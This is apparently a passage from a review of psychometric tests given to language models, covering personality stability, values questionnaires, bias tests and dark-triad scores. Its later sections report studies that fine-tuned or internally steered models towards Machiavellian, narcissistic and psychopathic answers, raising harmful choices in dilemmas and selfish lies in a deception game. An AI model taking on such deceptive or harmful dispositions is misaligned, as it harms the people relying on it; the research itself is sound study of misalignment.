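A difference between generations means little if a single model's score changes as much from week to week. Bodroža and colleagues compared each model's answers on two dates using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa is 1 when all the answers are the same and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. They report that none of the models received an update in between.

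| Model | Kappa on the five BFI-2 scales, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.79 to 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 to 0.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| Llama 3 Sonar Large | 0.53 to 0.97 |
| GPT-3 | 0.35 to 0.93 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.16 to 0.76 |
| GPT-4 | −0.23 to 0.49 |

They conclude that GPT-4 and Gemini lack temporal stability. GPT-4's individual answers were unstable, but its scores were much more stable. Its neuroticism score was 2.33 on both dates, despite a kappa of −0.23. Its conscientiousness score was also the same both times, with a kappa of −0.20. GPT-4 apparently gave a similar mix of high and low ratings each time but attached them to different items. A score produced this way is repeatable but reflects little of the items' content.

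GPT-4o shows the reverse. Its neuroticism kappa was a respectable 0.76, but its two scores, 2.75 and 3.33, were 0.58 points apart (a standard deviation of 0.41). That gap is larger than the 0.46-point difference between the average scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4o.

Kappa can also be low for a model that hardly changes its answers. GPT-3's kappa for honesty-humility was 0. But its average of 4.91 and standard deviation of 0.13 imply that it gave the top answer to all 16 items on one date and to nearly all of them on the other. When one set of answers is all the same, kappa is 0 no matter how closely the other set matches it.

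Two tests are also too few to show how much a model's scores normally vary. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes how Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the BFI every two weeks for about four months. The scores stayed stable even though OpenAI changed the version during that time. This result covers only one model, though, and companies can replace the version behind a name without notice. *From Prompts to Constructs* argues that evidence of reliability from one version doesn't carry over to the next.

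*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) measured the stability of people's and models' scores differently, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. For people, it reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.93 between scores on two occasions, which measure whether people keep their rank relative to each other. For the models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, it measured the variance of each model's scores over 100 runs. That variance could be tiny even if a model's scores were indistinguishable from every other model's.

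Tosato, Lemay and colleagues found in *LLMs and Personalities* that shuffling the BFI's questions also made scores vary widely in models of different sizes. *From Prompts to Constructs* reports that by the end of a long conversation, a model may contradict its earlier answer to an identical item. A researcher who uses one fixed question order for every model will not notice either effect, and may mistake a reaction to the order for a difference between generations.

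### What temperature does to neuroticism and extraversion

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave the BFI-2 to six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. As temperature increased, neuroticism fell (a correlation of −0.59) and extraversion rose (0.50). The other three traits had no significant relationship with temperature. Neuroticism was also the only trait on which the six models did not differ significantly, so temperature may affect it more than the choice of model does.

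Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou compare this with studies in which more creative people are less neurotic and more extraverted, treating temperature as a rough stand-in for creativity. A simpler possible explanation is that temperature changes how often the model gives its less likely answers. Suppose a model gives "4" a probability of 0.40 on a neuroticism item, "2" a probability of 0.35 and "1" a probability of 0.25. At temperature 0 it always answers 4. At temperature 1 it samples from these probabilities and its answers average 2.55, so the score falls by almost a point and a half with no change in the model itself.

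Temperature probably has little effect on scores at ordinary settings. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou collected only one answer per item at each temperature, and the answers became unstable above about 0.5. In Miotto and colleagues' larger sample, GPT-3's agreeableness changed most, rising from 3.10 at temperature 0 to 3.28 at temperature 1. Its extraversion rose from 3.50 to 3.58, and its emotionality fell from 3.10 to 3.06. If other models behave similarly, temperature explains differences between studies much less well than the number of questions shown at once.

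### Models of 2025 and 2026

The models in the table of scores all date from 2024 or earlier. Researchers have tested later models, but the results can't be compared directly with the older scores. Shirakashi (2025), in *Personality Convergence in Large Language Models*, gave the original BFI to eight models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Bhandari and colleagues tested only one of those eight, GPT-4o mini, and they used reworded items.

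When Shao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and eight other models in 2026, the models left many items unanswered, especially those on emotional stability. Miotto and colleagues had to discard only 1.73 per cent of GPT-3's answers. Scores from the two generations may therefore differ partly because the newer models skipped items.

Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, tested 22 models, including five OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Each model rated itself from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposites, such as "cruel" and "kind". The researchers used these ratings to place the models on six dimensions derived from the public's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The commercial models resembled heroic, kind, traditional and bookish characters, and their closest matches included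 the android Data from *Star Trek*. This fits an agreeable self-description, but no conversion exists from these dimensions to Big Five scores.

Prama and colleagues also read the developers' documents, such as model cards and OpenAI's Model Spec, and counted the traits they described. Across all developers, the most common traits were being knowledgeable, competent and obedient. Kindness was the most common trait in Anthropic's documents for Claude but was not among the top three for any other developer. These counts partly reflect how much each company publishes, but they give little reason to expect every company's models to become warmer with each release.

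The widest comparison suggests that any generational trend is small. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave 244 models from 49 families the Big Five inventory whose items, once adapted, made the most sense for a language model. Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores, so differences between generations can account for no more than that. If the scores as a whole had a standard deviation of one point, the models' averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.17.

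The same study compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found a systematic shift towards socially desirable traits. Several independent comparisons have now found this shift between training stages. The evidence for a shift between generations is much weaker. One appears between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but the OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o show no consistent rise in agreeableness or fall in neuroticism.

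## What do values questionnaires show?

Personality items cover how a respondent usually behaves, while values questionnaires cover what they consider important, such as helping friends or being rich. Instruction-tuned models consistently rate care for others and tolerance above power, and by a wider margin than people do. It is less clear whether their ratings form a coherent set of priorities. Models' scores on related tests of sexism and racism did not match their behavior in practical tasks, which is another reason for caution.

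### Schwartz's theory of values

Most of this work uses a theory of basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It has ten values in four groups. A 2012 version divides them into 19.

| Group | Basic values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition |
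| Self-transcendence | benevolence (care for people one knows), universalism (tolerance, and concern for all people and for nature) |

The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so the last, universalism, is next to the first, self-direction. Neighbouring values share a motive, and opposite values conflict. For example, someone who cares about acting independently will probably also like novelty and care less about conformity. To check this in people, psychologists correlate the ratings of every pair of values, then plot the values as points so that strongly correlated ones are close together. This technique, called multidimensional scaling, produces roughly a circle in the expected order.

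The usual test is the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item briefly describes a person, such as someone who wants a lot of money and expensive things. The respondent rates how similar that person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The original has 40 items and the revised version has 57, three for each of the 19 values it measures. The European Social Survey uses a 21-item version, the Human Values Scale.

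### Why researchers centre the ratings

All the items are keyed in the same direction, so a respondent who tends to give high ratings will seem to value everything. Researchers correct for this by centring the scores on the respondent's own average. *AI and My Values* (2026) gives the formula:

centred score = mean rating of the value's items − mean rating of all the items

Miotto and colleagues gave GPT-3 the Human Values Scale as well as HEXACO. In their table, nine of GPT-3's ten average value scores are above 5 out of 6, although they write that all ten are between 4 and 5. The mean of the ten averages is 5.45, which is close enough to the mean of all the items to use here. The table in this report shows six of the ten values.

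| Value | GPT-3's average | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.95 | +0.50 |
| Universalism | 5.92 | +0.47 |
| Security | 5.87 | +0.42 |
| Achievement | 5.62 | +0.17 |
| Power | 5.34 | −0.11 |
| Conformity | 4.51 | −0.94 |

Judging by its raw score, GPT-3 appears to value power highly. After centring, its power score is slightly below its own average, and its benevolence score is half a point above that average.

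Centring cannot separate values that received the same rating. At temperature 0.1, GPT-3 gave the highest possible rating to six values, including benevolence and power, so they stay tied after centring. At temperature 1, benevolence averaged 5.82 and power 4.57. The high ratings may also partly reflect a tendency to answer "1", which meant "very much like me" in Miotto and colleagues' prompt. A model with that tendency would appear to endorse every value strongly.

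### How do models rank the values?

Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, gave the 57-item questionnaire to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times each. They compared the results with those of 53,472 people in 49 countries. All four models put more weight on universalism and self-direction than the people did, and less on achievement, power and security.

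However, the researchers told each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style and asked how well each statement reflected that style, rather than asking the model to describe itself. The profiles therefore show how the models describe their developers' intentions, which is closer to a trained self-description than to a trait.

In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024), Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues used the same questionnaire and human data with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. They put all 57 items in one prompt and ran five versions of it 300 times each, at two temperatures. The plain version contained only the instructions. The other four told the model to answer as someone with a particular name, as someone of a given age, gender, job and hobby, as a character it had written itself, or as someone who holds one value, such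 as obeying all rules and laws. Rozen and colleagues call the last version value anchoring.

For many combinations of model and prompt, the ranking of the 19 values correlated with the human ranking at more than 0.8, but GPT-4 with the plain prompt had a very low correlation. The table gives centred scores for value anchoring at temperature 0.

| | Benevolence (caring) | Universalism (tolerance) | Universalism (nature) | Security (societal) | Power (dominance) |
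|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 | 0.37 | −0.10 | 0.32 | −1.40 |
| GPT-4 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 0.98 | 0.41 | −2.14 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.52 | 1.93 | 1.17 | −0.49 | −2.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 1.14 | 0.55 | 0.34 | −2.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −1.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.21 | −0.01 | −1.72 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.57 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.11 | −2.30 |

The gap between tolerance and dominance is 1.77 points in people and 2.66 to 4.07 points in the models. The models' averages describe characters they were asked to play, some of whom the prompt told to prize power, and not the models' default answers. When the prompt gave only a name, the gap was wider, at about 3.5 to 4.6 points.

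The results for security are inconsistent. The review by Ye and colleagues lists security among the values that models favour, along with conformity, whereas Hadar-Shoval and colleagues found that models gave it less weight than people do. In Rozen and colleagues' data, GPT-4 scored slightly above people on societal security and Gemini Pro scored far below, so how models compare with people probably depends on the model.

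None of these studies gave a values questionnaire to both a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Rozen and colleagues leave open whether models learn their value profiles from the original training text or in post-training, and suggest testing models at successive stages of training. GPT-3 ranked power sixth of ten values, while both kinds of power came last in all six of Rozen and colleagues' models under value anchoring. This comparison is only weak evidence about where the profiles come from, because the questionnaire, the prompt and the direction of the scale all differed.

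*Value Portrait* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, score higher on universalism and benevolence than their "base" versions. Those versions appear to be ordinary assistants without the reasoning training, so this comparison does not fill the gap either.

### Does the circle appear in models' answers?

Miotto and colleagues found that GPT-3's ratings of different values were almost uncorrelated (below 0.25), whereas people's ratings correlate more strongly. This was almost inevitable because GPT-3 answered each item in a fresh context, so at a given temperature its answers about benevolence were independent of its answers about universalism. Independent answers do not correlate, even if the model has clear priorities on average. GPT-3's values looked more human when the researchers gave it a memory of its earlier responses.

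Rozen and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the whole questionnaire at once. They mapped the correlations between values for each model and prompt, aligned the map with the human one and added up the squared distances between matching points, so a sum of 0 would be a perfect match.

| Prompt | Distance from the human map, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Name | 0.12 to 0.71 |
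| Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Character written by the model | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value anchoring | 0.10 to 0.23 |

With the plain prompt, the models either barely varied from run to run or answered items about the same value inconsistently. Rozen and colleagues conclude that a language model cannot be treated as an individual with coherent priorities. The inconsistent answers support that conclusion, but the lack of variation does not, because a person with firm priorities would also give the same ratings 300 times, leaving no variation to correlate.

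Value anchoring came closest to reproducing the human circle of values. The prompt mentioned only one value, but the models also rated its neighbours higher and the opposite values lower. They had evidently learned which values go together in people, either from ordinary writing or from accounts of Schwartz's theory in their training text. That makes them good at playing a consistent character, but it is not evidence that they hold such values when nobody has assigned them a character. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) extends the method by pairing the 40-item questionnaire with measures of behaviour, including a charity game that sets self-interest against generosity.

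*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, by Ye, Xie and colleagues, measures values from free text instead of ratings. This matters because, according to Ye and colleagues' review, models' questionnaire answers often express different values from their open-ended answers.

*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) compares five value dimensions built for language models with Schwartz's values. The comparison reproduces part of Schwartz's circle, the opposition between openness to change and conservation. Models that scored high on the risk-taking dimension also scored high on self-direction (a correlation of 0.60) and stimulation (0.58), and low on security (−0.78), conformity (−0.72) and tradition (−0.57). If risk-taking were the only link between self-direction and security, those two values would correlate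 at about 0.60 × −0.78 = −0.47. Some of this pattern follows from the definitions, since risk-taking is nearly the opposite of security.

The other opposition is weaker. The social responsibility dimension correlated at 0.65 with benevolence and −0.35 with power, but was unrelated to achievement, which should also lie opposite benevolence.

### Tests of morality, sexism and racism

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty to their group, authority and purity. In the United States, liberals tend to score higher on care and fairness, and conservatives on the other three. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) gave the questionnaire to models such as BERT, an older type that fills in missing words and does not hold conversations. Their answers mostly stressed moral norms associated with conservative views.

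Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models the same questionnaire, along with the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory and the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale. The sexism inventory covers hostile sexism (the belief that women try to control men) and benevolent sexism (the belief that women are pure and need men's protection). The racism scale includes the belief that Black Americans would do as well as white Americans if they tried harder. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and several sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The researchers gave each item in a fresh context and ran every test five times.

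When Jung and colleagues reworded the items, most models gave the same answers about as often as a sample of 144 people did. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. On the sexism inventory, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers after the reversal, while Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91 per cent. Gemma 3 1B's answers on the racism scale all changed when the options were reversed, but none changed when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon. A model that chose answers by position, regardless of the item, would produce this pattern.

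The scores were related to one another roughly as they are in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a rank correlation of 0.47). Benevolent sexism rose with respect for authority (0.43), and hostile sexism fell as fairness rose (−0.37). However, none of these correlations reaches the roughly 0.48 needed for statistical significance in a two-sided test with 17 models. Several of the models also come from the same family, so their scores may not be independent.

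Jung and colleagues then compared the scores of 16 of the models with their behaviour in tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods in ten US cities to users who differed only in race. For morality, they gave advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the moral foundation being tested. The test scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour. The correlations were negative for sexism and racism, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in the tasks.

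The sexism task is a weak measure. All 16 models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, where 1 would mean no stereotyping, so small errors could change their ranking. The task also treats a list of "communal" words as stereotypically female, and that list includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman uses "her" where a letter about a man uses "him" or "his", so it will contain more "communal" words even if the letters are otherwise identical.

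The housing results are harder to dismiss. Jung and colleagues rated each neighbourhood on seven indicators, such as income and unemployment, and added up the standardised scores. The neighbourhoods Qwen 2.5 72B recommended to white users scored 3.21 higher than those it recommended to Black users, an average of nearly half a standard deviation per indicator. The gap was 0.86 for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B. Within a model family, larger models tended to show more bias in this task while scoring as less racist on the questionnaire.

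Model size could explain both halves of that pattern. A larger model is more likely to have learned the approved answer to a blunt statement about race, and it has also learned more about which neighbourhoods are prosperous and who lives there. A very small model may treat users equally only because it cannot tell the neighbourhoods apart. The negative correlation therefore shows that a low racism score does not guarantee fair treatment, but not that a low score makes a model more biased.

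Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions on sensitive subjects trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. This would also help explain why their results differ from those of Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, who found that models' value profiles strongly predicted their answers to mental health dilemmas. Those dilemmas required an explicit choice between opposing values, so they resemble a questionnaire much more than a request for housing advice does.

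## What do dark-triad questionnaires show?

Dark-triad questionnaires ask about manipulation, self-importance and cruelty, and some of their statements are so bad that almost any assistant would reject them. Instruction-tuned models nonetheless score about as high as people on Machiavellianism and narcissism, though most score lower on psychopathy. Much of this pattern comes from how the items are worded and keyed. Two 2026 experiments in which researchers changed the models are more informative than the default scores.

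### Three traits in 27 statements

People high on any of the three traits tend to pursue their own gain and care little about harming others. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (Speed, 2023) describes how the traits differ. Machiavellianism combines cynicism with planning, so a Machiavellian person builds a reputation and forms alliances. Narcissism is a grandiose self-image with underlying insecurity. Psychopathy adds impulsiveness and thrill-seeking to callousness.

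The usual test is the Short Dark Triad, which Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus developed for people. Respondents rate 27 statements from 1 to 5, nine each for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. One Machiavellianism statement is that it is wise to save up information to use against others later. A narcissism statement is that others see the respondent as a born leader, and a psychopathy statement is that revenge should be fast and nasty.

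Several items make little sense for a language model. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) reprints the Machiavellianism and narcissism scales, which include statements that the respondent has been compared to celebrities and that group activities are dull without them. The reverse-keyed narcissism items, which cover disliking attention, being embarrassed by compliments and being an average person, are a bigger problem. A model that rejects all three because it has no feelings and is not a person has answered accurately, but each rejection raises its narcissism score.

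As on the BFI, the keying affects the scores of a respondent who ignores the items. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, count five reverse-keyed items in the questionnaire. Three are on the narcissism scale, two on the psychopathy scale and none on the Machiavellianism scale. The table shows the scores that three fixed answering habits would produce.

| Answer to every item | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
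|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (disagree) | 1.00 | 2.33 | 1.89 |
| 3 (neither) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 (slightly agree) | 4.00 | 3.33 | 3.56 |

The average human scores are 2.96, 2.97 and 2.09, the last of which is for psychopathy. A model that always chose the middle option would therefore score about average on the first two traits and well above average on psychopathy.

### Scores from GPT-3 onwards

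Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, gave the questionnaire to GPT-3 and later extended the work to newer models. They asked whether the model agreed with each statement and why, put the five options in all 120 possible orders, and collected three answers for each order. They took the human averages above from ten studies with 7,863 participants in total. They describe the human standard deviations, which are 0.61 to 0.65, as the spread between the ten studies' averages, but figures that large are more likely to be the spread between people.

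A different team, Li and colleagues (2024), included the same questionnaire in the *Quantifying AI Psychology* benchmark and used the same human averages. Their prompt asked for only a number. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) report the newest averages in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, for seven models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All these studies used a scale from 1 to 5.

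| Model | Study | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | ten studies | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.09 |
| GPT-3 | Li and colleagues (2022) | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 |
| InstructGPT | same | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | same | 3.26 | 3.34 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4 | same | 3.19 | 3.37 | 1.85 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | same | 3.31 | 3.36 | 2.69 |
| ChatGPT | Li and colleagues (2024) | 3.00 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
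| GPT-4 | same | 2.44 | 2.78 | 1.44 |
| GLM4 | same | 2.67 | 3.22 | 1.78 |
| Qwen-Turbo | same | 3.00 | 3.56 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | same | 3.11 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| Llama 3 70B | same | 3.00 | 3.22 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B | same | 3.00 | 2.78 | 2.00 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | same | 2.78 | 2.11 | 1.56 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | same | 2.78 | 3.67 | 1.33 |
| Average of seven models | Lulla and colleagues | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
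| Llama 3.3 70B | Berg and Lulla | 3.00 | 3.03 (calculated from the total) | 1.65 |

The 2022 paper's original title asked whether GPT-3 demonstrates psychopathy. GPT-3's psychopathy score of 2.93 is 1.3 human standard deviations above the average person's. But GPT-3 is a base model, and all three of its scores are close to 3, which is what a model would get if its answers did not depend on the items. The method also biased the results slightly towards agreement, because the researchers' software counted an answer that only repeated the statement as "agree".

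The paper's main finding is that InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score higher than GPT-3 on Machiavellianism and narcissism despite their safety training. But if GPT-3's scores are meaningless, they can't serve as a baseline for whether post-training raised these traits. GPT-4's Machiavellianism score is also only 0.06 points higher than GPT-3's. On TRAIT, the scenario test in which base models gave more meaningful answers, scores for all three dark traits fell with post-training.

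Some of the 2024 results are clearly non-answers. ChatGPT and Mistral 7B both scored exactly 3.00 on Machiavellianism with no variation between items, so they must have answered 3 to all nine. Llama 3 8B did the same on narcissism. Li and colleagues (2024) treat low variation as a sign of a stable trait and describe ChatGPT's pattern as the most stable, but a model that avoids taking a position can also give answers that don't vary.

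GPT-4's Machiavellianism score differs by 0.75 points between the two studies, which is more than one human standard deviation. As with the Big Five, this gap is too large for models from different papers to be ranked against each other.

### A different scale with different norms

*On the Psychology of GPT-4* (Barua, Brase and colleagues, 2024) reports much lower scores for GPT-4, but some of the difference is an artefact of the response scale. The study used the Dirty Dozen, which has only four items per trait and a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 3 is the midpoint on the Short Dark Triad but fairly low on the Dirty Dozen. Barua and colleagues nevertheless put the two sets of scores in one table and compared them directly.

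The same table swaps the human averages for narcissism and psychopathy, which the text gives as 4.88 and 2.47. Someone who read only the table would conclude that GPT-4 is more narcissistic than people and far less psychopathic. The results below use the averages from the text, which match the paper's discussion.

| Trait | GPT-4, range over three temperatures | People | GPT-4 rescaled to 1–5 | People rescaled to 1–5 |
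|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 1.65 to 2.00 | 3.78 | 1.33 to 1.50 | 2.39 |
| Narcissism | 2.83 to 3.85 | 4.88 | 1.92 to 2.43 | 2.94 |
| Psychopathy | 2.10 to 2.50 | 2.47 | 1.55 to 1.75 | 1.74 |

The rescaled columns use (score + 1) / 2, which maps 1 to 1 and 9 to 5. Rescaling corrects for the range of the scale but does not make two questionnaires equivalent. GPT-4 scored well below people on Machiavellianism and narcissism and about the same as people on psychopathy, which is almost the reverse of its pattern on the Short Dark Triad.

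The items may explain the reversal. In the Dirty Dozen, an example item for Machiavellianism is tending to manipulate others to get one's way, and one for narcissism is wanting to be admired, both of which are easy to reject. The Short Dark Triad mixes such statements with prudent ones, such as keeping secrets or avoiding open conflict with people who may be useful later. A model can agree with those as sensible advice without endorsing manipulation.

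In the 2022 study, Llama 2 Chat slightly agreed that one must win over important people whatever it takes. Its explanation, that their support can be crucial for reaching a goal, reads like careers advice. It also agreed that people who cross it always regret doing so. That rating counted towards psychopathy, although the model's explanation was that revenge leads to more conflict and suffering.

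### Why narcissism can stay high in a helpful model

Developers train assistants to sound capable and sure of themselves. Some of the same qualities raise the score on the narcissism scale: being seen as a leader, being comfortable with attention and not thinking of oneself as average. A model can therefore score high without any sense of entitlement.

Speed's results support this reading. She gave the Short Dark Triad to GPT-3.5 several times in mid-2023, and to GPT-4 once, after asking the model to pretend it was not an AI. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote that it had built a character from positive human traits. Its narcissism score was above the human average every time, while its Machiavellianism score was below average and its psychopathy score was average or lower. Speed then asked GPT-3.5 to build a character from negative traits instead. The Machiavellianism and psychopathy scores rose to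 just above the human average, but the narcissism score fell well below it. The negative character also scored extremely low for self-esteem on another questionnaire. If the narcissism items mainly measured a dark trait, a deliberately unpleasant character should have scored higher on them.

This was a single session with one model, and Speed reports that most of her personality measures varied widely between sessions. But Berg and Lulla found a similar result by a very different method. When they altered the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B to make it less antisocial, its Machiavellianism and psychopathy scores fell while its narcissism score rose from about 3.0 to 3.47.

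### Training a model on dark answers

Researchers can learn more from a score if they change the model in a known way and check whether the score changes as expected. In an early example, Li and colleagues (2022) used 4,318 answers to Big Five items, taken from models with agreeable, calm profiles, for preference training on Llama 2 Chat 7B. The model's Machiavellianism score fell from 3.31 to 2.16, narcissism from 3.36 to 2.52 and psychopathy from 2.69 to 1.93. Training on pleasant answers to one questionnaire thus lowered scores on another, but the researchers did not test whether the model also acted differently.

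Lulla and colleagues trained models in the opposite direction and did include other tasks. They started with seven assistants: four OpenAI models, two Gemini Flash models and Llama 3.3 70B. The training data were older questionnaires on each trait, with 36 items for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy. The training answer to each item was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever indicated more of the trait. They reworded some items so that each answer was correct half the time, which kept a model from succeeding by always agreeing. OpenAI's usage policies blocked 20 of the psychopathy items, so the OpenAI models were trained on the other 44.

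The researchers then gave each model the Short Dark Triad, moral dilemmas and a game in which it could lie to another player for its own benefit. Harming someone would serve a greater good in half of the dilemmas and would be wrong on any common view in the other half. The table gives the averages over the seven models.

| Measure | Original models | Trained on Machiavellianism | Trained on narcissism | Trained on psychopathy |
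|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism score | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 |
| Narcissism score | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 |
| Psychopathy score | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 |
| Chose harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 70.6% |
| Chose harm that was clearly wrong | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% |
| Selfish lies, out of three chances | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |

Training on 36 questionnaire answers raised the model's Machiavellianism score on the Short Dark Triad by a point and a half, more than two standard deviations of human scores. The model's choices in dilemmas also changed, although the dilemmas were not part of the questionnaire or the training data.

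The training did not produce three distinct characters, though. Every dark variant scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it was trained on, and the Machiavellian variant scored higher on psychopathy than the psychopathic one did. A simpler description is that the models learned to answer as a generally bad person. Lulla and colleagues see trait-specific parallels between the models and 318 people who took the same tests. For example, people who told more selfish lies scored higher on narcissism, and the narcissistic models lied most. But the statistical model used for the human result had a cross-validated R² of −0.09, so it predicted narcissism worse than guessing the average for everyone.

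The Short Dark Triad was also less independent of the training than it looks, because some of its items closely paraphrase items in the training questionnaires, although none are identical. The narcissism training data covered embarrassment at compliments twice and also included discomfort at being the centre of attention, and the Short Dark Triad has items on both. The dilemmas are therefore better evidence of a wider change.

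Even there, the models chose from fixed options about imaginary situations, which is closer to answering another questionnaire than to behaviour in use. They also received a system prompt stating that they had been trained to simulate personality profiles and that their responses should reflect those traits, so some of the change may be role-play on instruction. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models had also become worse at following other instructions.

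They also trained "light" variants on the opposite answers, and these averaged 1.89 across the three traits. The paper compares this with an original average of 2.73, but 2.73 is the score for Machiavellianism alone. The three original scores average 2.51, so the drop was about 0.6 points, not 0.8.

### Changing the model from the inside

Berg and Lulla altered a model's internal activity instead of training it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many patterns called features. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature while the model writes, which is called steering.

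The researchers looked for suitable features in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. In the contrast method, the model responded to 140 dark-triad items twice, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one, and the researchers picked three features that differed most between the two sets of responses. In the label method, they searched the features' descriptions for words such as "narcissistic". They then measured the effect of each set of features on the Short Dark Triad, on the two kinds of moral dilemma, and on 12 short scenarios they wrote. The scenarios are scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more antisocial choices.

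| Condition | Short Dark Triad | Scenarios | Chose harm that was clearly wrong | Chose harm for a greater good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Contrast features strengthened | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
| Contrast features weakened | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% | 36% |
| Label features strengthened | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Told to be Machiavellian | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

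The label features raised the questionnaire score by 0.4 points but did not change the model's responses to the scenarios. In the dilemmas, however, the same features more than doubled the rate of harmful choices, so Berg and Lulla go slightly too far in concluding that these features affect only how the model describes itself.

The dilemma results are hard to interpret because harmful choices also increased when the researchers weakened the antisocial features, which should have made such choices less common. Steering may disturb the model's judgement whether it strengthens or weakens the features. When Berg and Lulla strengthened five features instead of three, the model gave no usable answer to three-quarters of the scenario items.

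The study claims that exploitation and deception are separate. Strengthening the contrast features made the model more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage and to take credit for a team's work, with both scores rising from 2.0 to 4.0. Its scores stayed at 1.0 in the two deception scenarios, which involved letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer. Its answers also did not change in a game that offered chances to lie.

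The game adds little support. The model recommended the same option even after the researchers swapped the two options' payoffs, so its choices evidently did not depend on the payoffs. The two deception scenarios are better evidence, because steering did not change their scores even though an instruction could raise them. When told to be Machiavellian, the model averaged 4.83 over all 12 scenarios, which is possible only if both deception scores rose to at least 3.

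But exploitation and deception are not clearly separated here. The steered model also became more willing to let a convenient misunderstanding stand, which Berg and Lulla count as exploitation, and, in one of the dilemmas, to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Both involve withholding the truth from someone. The result shows that antisocial answers don't all rise together, but establishing a clean split between exploiting and deceiving would require more than two deception items and more than one model.

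Berg and Lulla report a change of 0.77 points on a five-point scale for the scenarios, with an effect size of 10.62. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The effect size is so high because it divides the change by the variation between five runs of the same model, which was close to zero.

### Benign disposition, or rejection of bad statements?

A benign model would score low on psychopathy, but so would any model that had learned to disagree with statements in favour of cruelty. The second explanation is enough to account for the default scores, which are lowest where the items are most plainly bad and close to the human average where the items mix in prudence and confidence. The models that Shao and colleagues tested also rarely declined to answer items on sadistic impulses, as one would expect if the approved answer was obvious.

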